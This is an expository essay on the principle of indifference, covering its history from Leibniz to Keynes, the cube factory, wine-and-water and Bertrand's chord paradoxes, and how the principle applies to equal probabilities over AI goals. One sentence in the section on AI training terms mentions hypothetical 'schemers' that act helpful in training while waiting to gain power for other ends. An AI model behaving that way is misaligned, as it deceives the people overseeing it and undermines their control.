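# The principle of indifference and equal probabilities over AI goals

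## What the principle of indifference says

Most of the goals that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could have would be harmful if a powerful system pursued them. People often infer from this that such a system will probably end up with a harmful goal. The step from "most" to "probably" relies on the principle of indifference, a much older rule in probability theory, under which possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart should get equal probability.

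The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle of indifference its present name and standard wording. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he wrote that if there is "no known reason for predicating of our subject one rather ..." of several alternatives, then the statements asserting each of them have "an equal probability" relative to what we know. Under this principle, someone who knows nothing that favours one answer over another should give each the same probability, but may have to give up those equal probabilities after learning more.

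Keynes went on to show that nobody can apply the rule mechanically. Suppose we draw a ball from an urn of black and white balls. We know that the balls differ in colour, and we treat each as equally likely to be drawn only because we have already judged that colour is irrelevant to the draw. That judgement would be wrong if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin, and we were drawing with a magnet. "No reason" therefore means no relevant reason, and the rule includes no test of relevance.

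### Finite lists and continuous quantities

The finite form of the principle applies to a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the partition has n members and we have no reason to favour any of them, each gets probability 1/n. A statement true in m of the n cases gets m/n. For example, each face of a die gets 1/6, and rolling an even number gets 3/6 because three faces are even.

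Numbers of this kind usually serve as priors, the probabilities that a person assigns before taking some evidence into account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives the example of a factory where three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, with fault rates of 4, 2 and 4 per cent. An inspector picks up a faulty item and asks which machine made it. The priors are the machines' shares of total output, which are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Bayes's theorem multiplies each prior by that machine's fault rate and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives updated probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

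A second inspector knows the fault rates but not the output figures. Using the principle of indifference, she gives each machine a prior probability of 1/3, and the same theorem then gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both inspectors have the same evidence, and for both of them a fault is twice as probable if the first machine made the item as it is if the second did (a likelihood ratio of 2). Their answers differ only because their priors differ. The axioms of probability don't determine those priors, and the principle of indifference is a proposed way to choose them.

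The finite form of the principle does not work when the list of possibilities is infinite. Suppose the possibilities are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but the total is zero if each number gets probability zero, and it grows without bound if each gets the same positive probability, however small. One can avoid this problem by denying that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti saw no real justification for that requirement, but most of modern probability theory depends on it.

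Continuous quantities such as lengths and weights also have infinitely many values, but the principle can still be applied to them. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, takes the case of a random number between 2 and 4. Any single number gets probability zero, so we instead give equal probability to intervals of equal length. The interval from 2 to 2.5 is a quarter of the range and gets probability 1/4. A density is a curve that represents such an assignment, with the area under the curve over an interval equal to that interval's probability. Here the curve is flat, at a height of 1/2, and the distribution is uniform.

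This example relies on a notion of length that the principle does not supply. In Shackel's general formulation, X is the whole set of possibilities and m is a measure on it, a rule that gives each set of possibilities a size, as length does for intervals. If we have no reason to discriminate between sets of equal size, then m(A) = m(B) implies P(A) = P(B), and the assignment P(A) = m(A)/m(X) satisfies this condition. Someone has to supply m before the principle can yield any probability. The choice of m usually comes with a parameterisation, a choice of variables for describing the possibilities. For instance, we can describe the cubes from a factory by edge length or by volume, and equal steps in length are not equal steps in volume. In the finite form, the measure is the number of cases, and counting seems so natural that it is easy to overlook that somebody chose the list of cases.

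### From Leibniz to Keynes

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz stated the idea in 1678 in *De incerti aestimatione*, a memorandum on how players should divide the stakes of a game they end early. He thought metaphysics could prove it: where things appear the same, we should form the same judgement about them, and so hold the same opinion about how they will turn out.

The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli applied the idea to dice and urns in his *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713. The faces of a die are alike and its weight is even, so there is no reason for one face to turn up more easily than another. But in the same chapter (translated by Oscar Sheynin in Bernoulli's *On the Law of Large Numbers*, 2005), Bernoulli confined the method almost entirely to games of chance. He wrote that nobody can list the diseases that might kill a man and say how much more easily the plague kills than rabies.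 In such matters he wanted to learn the ratio of cases from observation. If 200 of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a certain Titius died within ten years, then Titius is twice as likely to die in that time as to survive it.

A century later Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case. He held that every event follows from earlier causes, so chance could not be a feature of the world. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* he treated it as an "expression of our ignorance of the true causes".

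None of these writers named the rule. Longwood University's short history, *The Principle of Indifference*, credits the German writer Johannes von Kries with first stating the principle explicitly, in 1886, and with calling it the "principle of insufficient reason". Keynes found that name "clumsy and unsatisfactory" and replaced it with "principle of indifference". Directly after stating the rule, he warned that it may lead to "paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions".

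### Ignorance, or a hypothesis about nature

In the 1730s the Academy of Sciences in Paris offered a prize for explaining why the planets move in planes so close to that of the sun's equator. Daniel Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, shared the 1734 prize. In *Physical and Astronomical Researches*, before offering a cause, he calculated how unlikely this alignment would be by chance, to show that it needed explaining. No orbit was inclined to the sun's equator by more than 7.5 degrees, while an orbit placed at random could be inclined by up to 90. Since 7.5 is a twelfth of 90, and astronomers then knew of six planets, the probability that all six would lie so close by chance is (1/12)^6, or 1 in 2,985,984.

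Bernoulli thought this method was the most correct in principle, but astronomers were unsure where the sun's equator lay. He therefore used a different main figure, odds of 1,419,856 to 1, which he derived from the fraction of the sphere's surface covered by a narrow belt containing all the orbits. A third method gave 371,292 to 1. The differences didn't trouble him, because any of these figures was enough for him to rule out chance.

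The calculation with twelfths rests on two assumptions, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen separates in *Indifference* (1989). The first is uniformity, meaning that equal ranges of angle get equal probability. The second is independence, meaning that the inclination of one orbit makes no difference to the probability of another's, so the six twelfths can be multiplied. Independence is also a kind of indifference, since it assumes no connection where we know of none. If 40 per cent of a population smoke and 10 per cent have lung cancer, someone with no other information would estimate that 4 per cent smoke and have lung cancer, and would be wrong, because smoking causes lung cancer. The two assumptions are at least consistent with each other. If height and weight are independent and each is uniformly distributed, then the pair is uniformly distributed over the rectangle of possible pairs.

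Van Fraassen also finds an ambiguity in calculations of this type. The figure of 3 in 10 million could be the right probability for a person who assumes nothing about how the planets came to be where they are, in which case it describes that person's ignorance. It could also be the probability given a factual hypothesis that no physical cause constrained the orbits and that nature, when unconstrained, produces every inclination equally often. A simpler case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference. You know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 as a measure of your information, but as a fact about the coin it is either 0 or 1, and you can't work out which by thinking about your own ignorance.

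Daniel Bernoulli's argument needs the factual reading. He wanted to refute the view that the orbits had fallen into place by chance, and he proposed that an atmosphere around the sun had drawn them towards its equator. The alignment of the planets can count against a hypothesis about how they came to be arranged, but it cannot show that someone who knew nothing about their origin was wrong to spread probability evenly. Leibniz had less need to separate the readings because, on van Fraassen's reconstruction, he believed in a God who does nothing without a sufficient reason, so there is no difference in the world without a reason for it. Even then, our failure to know of a reason is weak evidence that none exists. Without that theology, the step from "we know of no reason" to "nature favours nothing" is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

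### What speaks for the principle

Much of the principle's appeal comes from how easily one can generalise it from cases where it works. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, uses the example of a coin toss, whose mechanics are the same for heads and tails and so give no reason to favour either. If we keep the phrase "no reason to favour either" but drop the mechanics, we get a rule for every subject, from tomorrow's stock market to life on a distant planet. The rule rests on the demand that we not prefer one possibility without a reason, which Norton regards as about as harmless as any demand in the theory of rationality. Unequal probabilities would seem to need a justification that, by hypothesis, nobody has. The rule is also useful because it gives numerical answers to questions with missing information.

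The principle has had at least one striking success. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines will cross a line. In van Fraassen's version, the needle has length 1 and the lines are 2 apart. The distance d from the needle's point to the nearest line lies between 0 and 1, and the angle θ between the needle and the lines runs from 0 to 2π. The needle crosses the line when d is no greater than sin θ. The possible pairs of d and θ fill a rectangle of area 2π, and the pairs that give a crossing fill the region under one arch of the sine curve, which has area 2. If d and θ are uniform and independent, the probability of a crossing is 2/(2π), or 1/π, about 0.32. People have carried out the experiment a number of times, and van Fraassen reports excellent agreement with Buffon's figure.

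It is unclear how much credit the principle deserves for this prediction. One could replace the angle with how far the needle reaches across the floor towards the line, a number between -1 and 1. A uniform distribution over that number and over d gives a probability of 1/4. There is a good argument for using the angle, since turning the whole floor should not affect the answer, and only the uniform distribution over angles stays the same under such a turn. But that argument relies on more than a lack of reasons to favour one value over another. The prediction also depends on how people drop needles. Someone who laid each needle between the lines and parallel to them would never see a crossing, whatever a bystander who didn't know this ought to expect.

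The same objection applies to coins and dice, the examples most people have in mind when they find the principle obvious. Norton observes that we make sure dice are perfect cubes and that players roll them with vigour. Jacob Bernoulli had earlier remarked that the inventors of games of chance made the cases equally easy so that the games would be fair. The probability of 1/6 for each face therefore rests on knowledge about the die and the throw, and its success is poor evidence for a rule about what to believe without such knowledge. If somebody tosses two coins, the probability of one head and one tail is 1/2. If a collector displays the two coins in a cabinet, however, one head and one tail is close to certain, because the collector probably wants visitors to see both sides.

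### Terms from AI training

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output, such as the next word of a text, from an input through many simple operations arranged in layers. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in those operations. A large network has many billions of parameters, which together with the network's design determine its output for every input.

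Developers set these numbers by starting from random values and training the network, usually with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the procedure scores the network on a small random batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each parameter to improve the score, and moves them all slightly that way. In reinforcement learning, where the system tries out actions, the score is a reward, a number that rates what the system did. Training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Reward is primarily a quantity in the training procedure, and a system that receives it doesn't necessarily want it.

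A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards across a range of circumstances. Developers don't write it directly into the network, and no single parameter records it. Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour in training. A system that gives helpful answers might be aiming to help, to score well, or, like the schemers in one well-known argument, to stay in favour until it can gain power for some other end. If all of these goals fit the training data equally well, which one the system learns depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Equal probabilities over goals can express either an observer's ignorance of that bias or the factual hypothesis that training favours no goal over any other. That hypothesis might well be false for SGD.

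## How the choice of list or variable changes the answer

There is often more than one reasonable way to list the possibilities or to choose a variable for a continuous quantity. Under the principle of indifference, different choices can give the same event different probabilities.

### Different lists of the same possibilities

Suppose a publisher binds its books in red, blue or green, and we know nothing else about the cover of a particular book. The principle of indifference gives red a probability of 1/2 if we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if we list the three colours. Both lists are partitions, and our evidence is the same in each case.

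In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes considered a book whose colour we know nothing about. The list "red or not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. The book can't be entirely two of these colours at once, so the probability that it is one of the three would be 3/2, which is impossible.

One can make a two-way list for any event, since it either happens or doesn't. Applying the principle to this list would give probability 1/2 to rolling a six and 1/2 to winning a lottery. The logician William Stanley Jevons made up the term "Platythliptic Coefficient" and gave probability 1/2 to the statement that such a coefficient is positive, because he thought no other value would be reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also give 1/2 to the statement that it is a perfect cube. George Boole held that complete ignorance of an event should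 be expressed as the indefinite 0/0, not 1/2.

If we give "not red" more weight than "red" because it covers more colours, the weight depends on who lists the colours. A dyer who counts scarlet and crimson separately has two entries where most people have one. Keynes raised the same difficulty with countries. If we know nothing about their areas or populations, the principle of indifference makes a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is therefore twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we start with "the British Isles" and "France", the principle makes those two equally likely. Keynes did not think that the number of names we know for the parts of a region was evidence about how many people live there.

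A famous miscount by D'Alembert shows that the choice of list can change the answer even with coins. His 1754 article *Croix ou Pile*, in the French *Encyclopédie*, considers a bet on getting heads at least once in two tosses. The usual method counts four combinations, three of which win, so the odds are 3 to 1. D'Alembert objected that the game ends as soon as heads comes up, which leaves three cases: heads, tails then heads, and tails then tails. Two of these win, so he concluded that the odds are only 2 to 1. For three tosses he got 3 to 1, where the usual method gives 7 to 1.

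D'Alembert's three cases form a valid partition, but he was wrong to treat them as equally probable. If the tosses are fair and independent, the cases have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the two winning cases add up to 3/4. Stopping the game early doesn't change how often the first toss lands heads. In another article, *Gageure*, he later printed what he called "very good objections" from Necker, a professor of mathematics in Geneva.

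We can correct d'Alembert because we know how coins behave. Without such knowledge, it may be unclear which count is right. Suppose an urn holds four balls, each black or white, in an unknown proportion. We could list the possible numbers of black balls, from zero to four, and give each a probability of 1/5. Or we could list the 16 ways of colouring the individual balls and give each a probability of 1/16. Six of the 16 have two black balls, so the probability of an even split is 3/8 rather than 1/5.

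The choice of list also affects what we can learn from a draw. If we draw a black ball and keep it out, the probability that the next one is black is 2/3 on the list of numbers. On the list of colourings it is still 1/2, and we would learn nothing about the remaining balls however many we drew. Keynes nevertheless preferred the list of colourings, because an even split can come about in six ways and a single black ball in only four, and he thought it a mistake to ignore this difference. Someone who expects samples to be informative has a reason to prefer the list of numbers, but that expectation is an assumption beyond the principle of indifference.

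Physicists face the same choice when they count the ways particles can occupy states. With two particles and two states, there are four arrangements if we treat the particles as distinct, and the particles share a state with probability 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three cases and the probability is 2/3. If no two particles can share a state, the probability is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that the second way of counting applies to photons and the third to electrons, while the first fits no known particles. Nobody could have discovered this from the principle of indifference alone.

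### Looking for the most basic list

Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle only to alternatives that we cannot split into further alternatives of the same form. This rules out "red or not red", because "not red" splits into black, blue and so on. It allows a list of countries as long as no country on the list contains another.

The remedy requires a most basic list, and some subjects don't have one. Norton points out that the colours of light form a continuous spectrum, so we can divide any range of colours into smaller ranges without end. He also shows that a conflict can arise with only a few possibilities. For example, someone might choose a square, we don't know how, from a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares. The board's five rows contain 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, and so do its five columns. If the rows are equally probable, the top and bottom squares each have a probability of 1/5,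 since each is a row by itself. Both are in the middle column, which must then have a probability of at least 2/5. But if the columns are equally probable, the middle column has a probability of 1/5.

Giving each square a probability of 1/13 would avoid the contradiction, and Keynes could defend this by pointing out that the rows contain unequal numbers of squares. This makes sense if somebody picked one square out of 13, but not if they first picked a row and then a square within it, and we don't know which they did.

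In some cases the choice of list causes no trouble. If a prize is behind one of three doors, the probability that you pick the right one is 1/3, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is implausible that we should worry about other descriptions of the problem. We could exchange any two doors without changing anything we know, but we could not exchange "door 1" with "not door 1", because "not door 1" covers two doors. What we know about the doors therefore supports listing all three over listing only "door 1" and "not door 1", whereas our ignorance about the colour of a book does not support one list over another.

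### How a change of variable changes a distribution

A continuous quantity has no list of cases to count, and the choice of variable plays the same role as the choice of list. An event keeps its probability when we describe it differently, and this determines the effect of changing the variable.

Let x be a quantity with density p_X, and let y be another quantity that we calculate from x by a smooth rule that never gives two values of x the same y. For example, x could be the edge length of a cube and y its volume. A small interval of width |dx| around x corresponds to a small interval of width |dy| around y. The statement that x lies in the first interval and the statement that y lies in the second describe the same event. The probability of a small interval is its width times the density, so

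p_Y(y)·|dy| = p_X(x)·|dx|

and dividing by |dy| gives the change-of-variables rule:

p_Y(y) = p_X(x)·|dx/dy|

The factor |dx/dy| is the amount of x per unit of y at that point. We need the absolute value because y may fall as x rises, and a density cannot be negative.

If x is uniform, then p_X is constant, so y is uniform only if |dx/dy| is also constant, which means that y = ax + b for some constants a and b. Shifting x by b leaves the height of the density unchanged, and rescaling x by a divides it by |a| everywhere. A distribution that is uniform in inches is therefore also uniform in centimetres. The same holds for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

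Other changes of variable do not preserve uniformity. If x is positive, then |dx/dy| is 1/(2√y) for y = x², 1/(3y^(2/3)) for y = x³, and 1/y² for y = 1/x. All three factors are larger when y is small, so a uniform distribution for x gives small values of y a higher probability density than large ones.

### The cube factory

Van Fraassen's standard example in *Indifference* is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. We know nothing else about its output and want the probability that a cube's edge is under 1 cm. We could also describe the cubes by face area, up to 4 cm², or by volume, up to 8 cm³. Having an edge under 1 cm is equivalent to having a face area under 1 cm², and to having a volume under 1 cm³.

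| Variable with a uniform distribution | Range | Resulting density of edge length L | Probability of an edge under 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | L/2 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 3L²/8 | 1/8 |

The third column comes from the change-of-variables rule. If volume V is uniform, its density is 1/8. Since V = L³, a small step in L covers 3L² times as much volume, so the density of L is 3L²/8. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 1/8 that the edge is shorter than 1 cm. The median edge length is 1 cm if length is uniform and about 1.59 cm if volume is uniform.

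More generally, a uniform distribution over the kth power of the edge length gives a probability of 1/2^k, for any positive k. With k = 10 this is less than 0.001, and with k = 1/10 it is about 0.93. We can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing a suitable k.

These answers contradict one another because they assign different probabilities to the same event on the same evidence. Van Fraassen thinks this is especially damaging because the principle's appeal came from symmetry. If two problems are essentially the same, they should have the same solution, but here rewording the problem changes the solution.

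Some questions about the cubes are much less sensitive to the choice of variable. For example, the probability that the second decimal digit of the edge length, in centimetres, is odd is 0.5 if length is uniform, 0.5025 if area is and about 0.504 if volume is. These values are close because the odd and even digits alternate in narrow strips, and none of the three densities changes much from one strip to the next. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this kind of argument for a gambling wheel with alternating black and white compartments, where any sufficiently smooth distribution makes the two colours almost equally probable. Keynes objected that smoothness is itself an assumption, since it amounts to supposing that every white alternative has a black one of nearly equal probability. The argument also does not help with the original question, because "under 1 cm" covers a single wide range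 of lengths rather than many narrow strips.

### Volume and density, wine and water

Keynes took another example from von Kries. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance, the volume of one unit of its mass, lies between 1 and 3. If specific volume is uniformly distributed, the probability that it is under 2 is 1/2. But density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and a specific volume under 2 means a density above 1/2. The interval from 1/2 to 1 is three quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1, so a uniform distribution over density gives the same event a probability of 3/4.

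Keynes attributed the conflict to how we measure such quantities. We can order substances from least to most dense, but the order does not determine which steps along it are equal. Specific volume and density are two conventions for numbering the same order. Either works in physics, where we can convert between them, but equal steps in one are unequal steps in the other. Keynes added that with a suitably chosen function, we could divide the range from 1 to 3 at any point and make the two parts equally probable.

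The mathematician Richard von Mises made a similar point with a mixture of wine and water. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of the mixture, with no less than 1 cc of either liquid, and we want the probability that water makes up 5 cc or more. There are three obvious variables:

- **The proportion of water** lies between 1/10 and 9/10. At least 5 cc of water means a proportion of at least 1/2, which is half of the range, so the probability is 1/2.
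- **The ratio of wine to water** lies between 1/9 and 9. At least 5 cc of water means a ratio of at most 1. The probability is (1 − 1/9)/(9 − 1/9) = (8/9)/(80/9) = 1/10.
- **The ratio of water to wine** also lies between 1/9 and 9, but now at least 5 cc of water means a ratio of at least 1. The probability is (9 − 1)/(9 − 1/9) = 9/10.

The ratios give such different answers because they stretch opposite ends of the range. Reducing the water from 5 cc to 1 cc raises the ratio of wine to water from 1 to 9, while increasing the water from 5 cc to 9 cc lowers the ratio only from 1 to 1/9. So a uniform distribution over this ratio puts nearly all of the probability on mixtures with little water.

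There is a good argument for answering 1/2 to this question. Nothing we know distinguishes wine from water, so "mostly wine" and "mostly water" should be equally probable. But the same argument does not determine the probability of at least 7 cc of water. A uniform distribution over the proportion gives 1/4. A distribution concentrated near 5 cc gives almost zero, and one concentrated near 1 cc and 9 cc gives almost 1/2, although both are symmetric between wine and water.

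### Choosing the natural variable

Judging one variable to be more natural than another, such as a cube's edge length rather than its volume, requires information about how the factory works. If workers set a saw to different lengths, a uniform distribution over length might be reasonable. If they pour varying amounts of molten iron into adjustable moulds, volume might be the better choice. But the principle was meant for cases in which such information is missing.

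Van Fraassen argues that we give up the principle if we take the common view that problems like the cube factory are badly posed until someone specifies which variable is uniform. He grants that asking for this may be reasonable, but anyone who already knows which variable is uniform can calculate the answer without the principle. Keynes similarly criticized the mathematician Émile Borel, who treated the choice of variable as a convention until observations confirmed its consequences. Borel thought that in practice we usually have some grounds for preferring one variable. Keynes replied that this leaves us with no answer when we don't.

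Scientific usage does not identify a single natural variable either. Physicists describe light by its wavelength or by its frequency, which is inversely related to wavelength. Norton compares the wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres with those from 600 to 700. The two ranges are equally wide in wavelength, but in frequency they span about 150 and 70 terahertz. A uniform distribution over wavelength makes the two ranges equally probable, while a uniform distribution over frequency makes the first more than twice as probable as the second. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of either variable would remove this conflict, because the two logarithms differ only by a sign and a shift. However, van Fraassen shows that this method fails for wine and water.

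*Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) proves a more general result in connection with Bertrand's puzzle about random chords of a circle. Indifference, however it is implemented, "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing", so one must supply that notion independently. Calling a variable natural is a claim about which sets of possibilities are the same size, and it needs support from outside the principle.

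### Dividing the range into a fine grid

We can also turn the continuous problem into a finite one by dividing the range into many small cells, treating them as equally probable, and counting them. Keynes recommended this for a point on a line. If the line is m times as long as a chosen interval, we can cut it into m such intervals and give each a probability of 1/m. The intervals can be as short as we like.

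For the cubes, we could cut the range of edge lengths into 200 cells of 0.01 cm. Of these, 100 are below 1 cm, so the probability is 1/2. Or we could cut the range of volumes into 800 cells of 0.01 cm³. Again 100 are below 1 cm³, but now the probability is 1/8. Making all the cells ten times smaller multiplies every count by ten, so both fractions stay the same. Cells of equal length cover very different volumes. The last one, from 1.99 to 2 cm, covers about 12 of the volume cells. Deciding which cells to treat as equal is therefore the same as choosing the variable.

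Ramsey (1922) used this point against Keynes in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, a review of Keynes's book. Suppose a density lies between 1 and 3. Dividing that range into two equal intervals makes the density equally likely to lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. Specific volume, the reciprocal of density, lies between 1/3 and 1, and dividing that range equally makes the density equally likely to lie between 1 and 3/2 or between 3/2 and 3. Keynes had described this contradiction earlier in his book, and Ramsey observed that it satisfied the conditions that were supposed to exclude it.

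Keynes had a partial answer. He had written that the grid could not be used for specific volume and density, because no definite units would make ranges of them equal, but he thought a line was different. This distinction does not help with the cube factory, where centimetres, square centimetres and cubic centimetres are all definite units and the three grids still give different answers.

A nineteenth-century writer, A. Nitsche, had proposed using the smallest physically distinguishable intervals, but these depend on the instrument. A ruler that reads to a tenth of a millimetre divides the cubes into equal steps of length, while a balance that reads to a hundredth of a gram divides them into equal steps of weight, and therefore of volume. Keynes replied that we often don't know how many distinguishable intervals there are, and that if we did, counting them might just give us another conventional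 scale.

Ramsey himself took a stricter view, keeping the principle only for a finite number of fully specific alternatives of the same kind, such as the faces of a die, when the evidence is symmetrical between them. For a point on a line or the density of a substance, he concluded that the evidence gives no probability.

### Mikkelson's solution for wine and water

Jeffrey Mikkelson proposed a more principled way to choose the variable in the wine and water problem. In his version, an unknown quantity of liquid contains only wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. The probability that this ratio is at most 2 is 5/8 if the ratio of wine to water is uniformly distributed, and 15/16 if the ratio of water to wine is.

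According to *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (Parker and Jeynes, 2023), Mikkelson distinguishes primary facts from derivative ones. He gets his answer of 5/6 by treating the amounts of the two liquids as primary and their ratio as derivative. Wine makes up between 1/4 and 3/4 of the total, and a wine-to-water ratio of at most 2 means it makes up at most 2/3. The interval from 1/4 to 2/3 is 5/6 of the whole range. We get the same answer if we start from water, because the amount of water is a fixed total minus the amount of wine, so if one is uniformly distributed, the other is too. For the 10 cc glass, the method gives a probability of 1/2 for at least 5 cc of water.

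This is better than choosing a variable by taste, since it gives a reason for preferring the amounts to either ratio. But it relies on the fixed total. Suppose somebody had poured one litre of wine and then an unknown amount of water, between 1/3 of a litre and 3 litres. A uniform distribution over the amount of water would give 15/16. If the water were fixed and the wine unknown, the answer would be 5/8. Mikkelson can accept all these answers, because the set-ups are different.

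The method does not generalise to the other examples. Specific volume is the ratio of volume to mass, and density is the ratio of mass to volume. If we imagine a fixed mass, the unknown amount is a volume, and specific volume should be uniformly distributed. If we imagine a fixed volume, the unknown amount is a mass, and density should be uniformly distributed. Von Kries's question fixes neither. For the cubes, edge length and volume are both amounts, and neither is a fixed total minus the other. One could argue that length is more basic because we calculate volume from it, or that volume is more basic because it measures how much iron there is. Mikkelson's reason for putting amounts before ratios doesn't favour either view.

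His solution has not settled the wine and water problem either. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, set out several alternatives and argued that a probability has meaning only relative to the set of possibilities on which it is defined. According to Parker and Jeynes, Burock thought that Mikkelson had added information without saying so. Burock applied the principle to the ratio and its inverse together and obtained 0.764, the result of giving equal probability to equal lengths along the curve that plots one against the other.

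Parker and Jeynes obtain 0.816. They combine a method based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, with Benford's law, the tendency of numbers in many data sets to begin with small digits. They say their answer is the same whichever ratio one starts from, because both ratios have a median of 1.114. But if the ratio of wine to water has a median of 1.114, its inverse must have a median of 1/1.114, or about 0.90. Their two calculations therefore describe different distributions, so the paradox remains.

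Michael Deakin, whose discussion Parker and Jeynes also report, concluded that any answer from 1/2 to 1 is possible. We get exactly this range if we require only that wine and water be treated alike, because half of the probability must then lie on each side of a ratio of 1, and the half above 1 can fall anywhere between 1 and 3. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) accepts this kind of result as normal. In its formal treatment, the principle of indifference can narrow down the possible distributions without selecting one. In its example of a rod, the principle requires only that the distribution stay the same when the rod is reflected end to end.

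## Bertrand's chord problem

The difficulty in the cube factory was choosing among edge length, face area and volume. In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a problem in which the quantities to choose from are less obvious. Someone draws a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle). What is the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Bertrand first asked about shorter chords, but later writers have mostly asked about longer ones.

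Let the circle have radius 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²). The sides of the triangle are 1/2 from the centre and have length √3, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when d is less than 1/2.

### Three answers

**Random endpoints.** We can fix one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at that point. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed corner. If the other end is uniformly distributed along the circle, the probability that the chord is longer than a side is 1/3. The result doesn't depend on which end we fix or where, since a circle looks the same from each of its points.

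**Random distance.** Choose a radius and consider the chords that cross it at right angles. A chord is longer than a side if it crosses the inner half of the radius. If the distance from the centre is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/2. Again, the choice of radius makes no difference.

**Random midpoint.** Every point inside the circle, apart from the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies within 1/2 of the centre. These midpoints fill a circle of area π/4, while the whole circle has area π. If the midpoint is uniformly distributed over the whole circle, the probability is 1/4.

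All three methods imply a distribution over the distance d, which the change-of-variables rule gives us:

| Method | Quantity assumed uniform | Density of the distance d | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Position along the circle | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance | Distance from the centre | 1 | 1/2 |
| Midpoint | Position of the midpoint, by area | 2d | 1/4 |

How much the methods disagree depends on the question. If Bertrand had asked about the side of an inscribed square, which is about 0.71 of the radius from the centre, the endpoint and midpoint methods would both have given 1/2, and the distance method about 0.71.

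### Borrowing a measure for chords

Chords differ from the edge lengths in the cube factory, although one could treat the table as another case of it, with the distance from the centre in place of the edge length. An edge length is already a number, and we can compare ranges of numbers by their length. A chord is a set of points, so a collection of chords is a set of sets of points. Area measures regions of the circle, so it doesn't give the size of a collection of chords, many of which cross one another.

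Shackel concludes that the set of chords has no natural measure and that we have to borrow one. We map each chord to something that has a measure, such as a point inside the circle or a pair of numbers. The size of a set of chords is then the size of the set it is mapped to. In 2026, critics raised a similar difficulty about the possible goals of AI systems.

The mapping does not justify the borrowed measure. We can pair every point on a 1 cm line with a point on a 2 cm line by doubling its distance from one end, but this does not make the lines equally long. Similarly, we can use midpoints to identify chords without accepting that equal areas of midpoints contain equally many chords. Since there are infinitely many mappings, Shackel thinks it likely that, for any given probability, some measure would produce it.

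Bertrand's presentation also left a gap. For the endpoint method he considered only chords from a single point, and for the distance method only chords in a single direction. These are different sets of chords, so they can contain different proportions of longer ones without contradiction. He relied on rotation to extend each result to all chords. Shackel compares this to seaside rock, a stick of candy with the same pattern all the way through, where the pink share of one slice equals the pink share of the whole stick. This step can be justified. The probability over all chords is 1/3 if both endpoints are uniform and independent, and 1/2 if direction and distance are uniform and independent.

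### Is it several questions?

Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it needs a unique solution and doesn't have one. Shackel points out two ways this can happen. The question may be definite but lack a unique answer, as when two equations for two unknowns are really the same equation. Or the question may be incomplete, because it is ambiguous or leaves something out. The chord problem threatens the principle of indifference only if its question is definite, since the principle was supposed to answer every definite question about probability.

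A defender of the principle can therefore argue that Bertrand asked several questions at once, each with its own answer, which Shackel calls the distinction strategy. The defender can instead argue that Bertrand asked one question with one right answer, which is the well-posing strategy. In 2007 Shackel held that these were the only options, though his 2024 book on the paradox discusses four kinds of solution.

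According to *Probability and Ambiguity* (2024), most authors attribute the paradox to the ambiguity of the question. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, gives a detailed version of this view. He distinguishes procedures that generate the chord from the circle itself, from outside it and from inside it. He arrives at seven different questions and allows that there may be infinitely many. In each case, uniformly distributing some geometric object produces a particular non-uniform distribution of chords. Marinoff concludes that the principle works for infinite sets as long as we state the problem unambiguously.

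In *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference*, Caputo and Buonocore (2025) describe an imaginary device for each answer. For the endpoint method, a straw pivots on a fixed point of the circle. For the distance method, a straw slides while keeping its direction. For the midpoint method, one straw turns about the centre while another slides along it, and the second straw's stopping point is the chord's midpoint.

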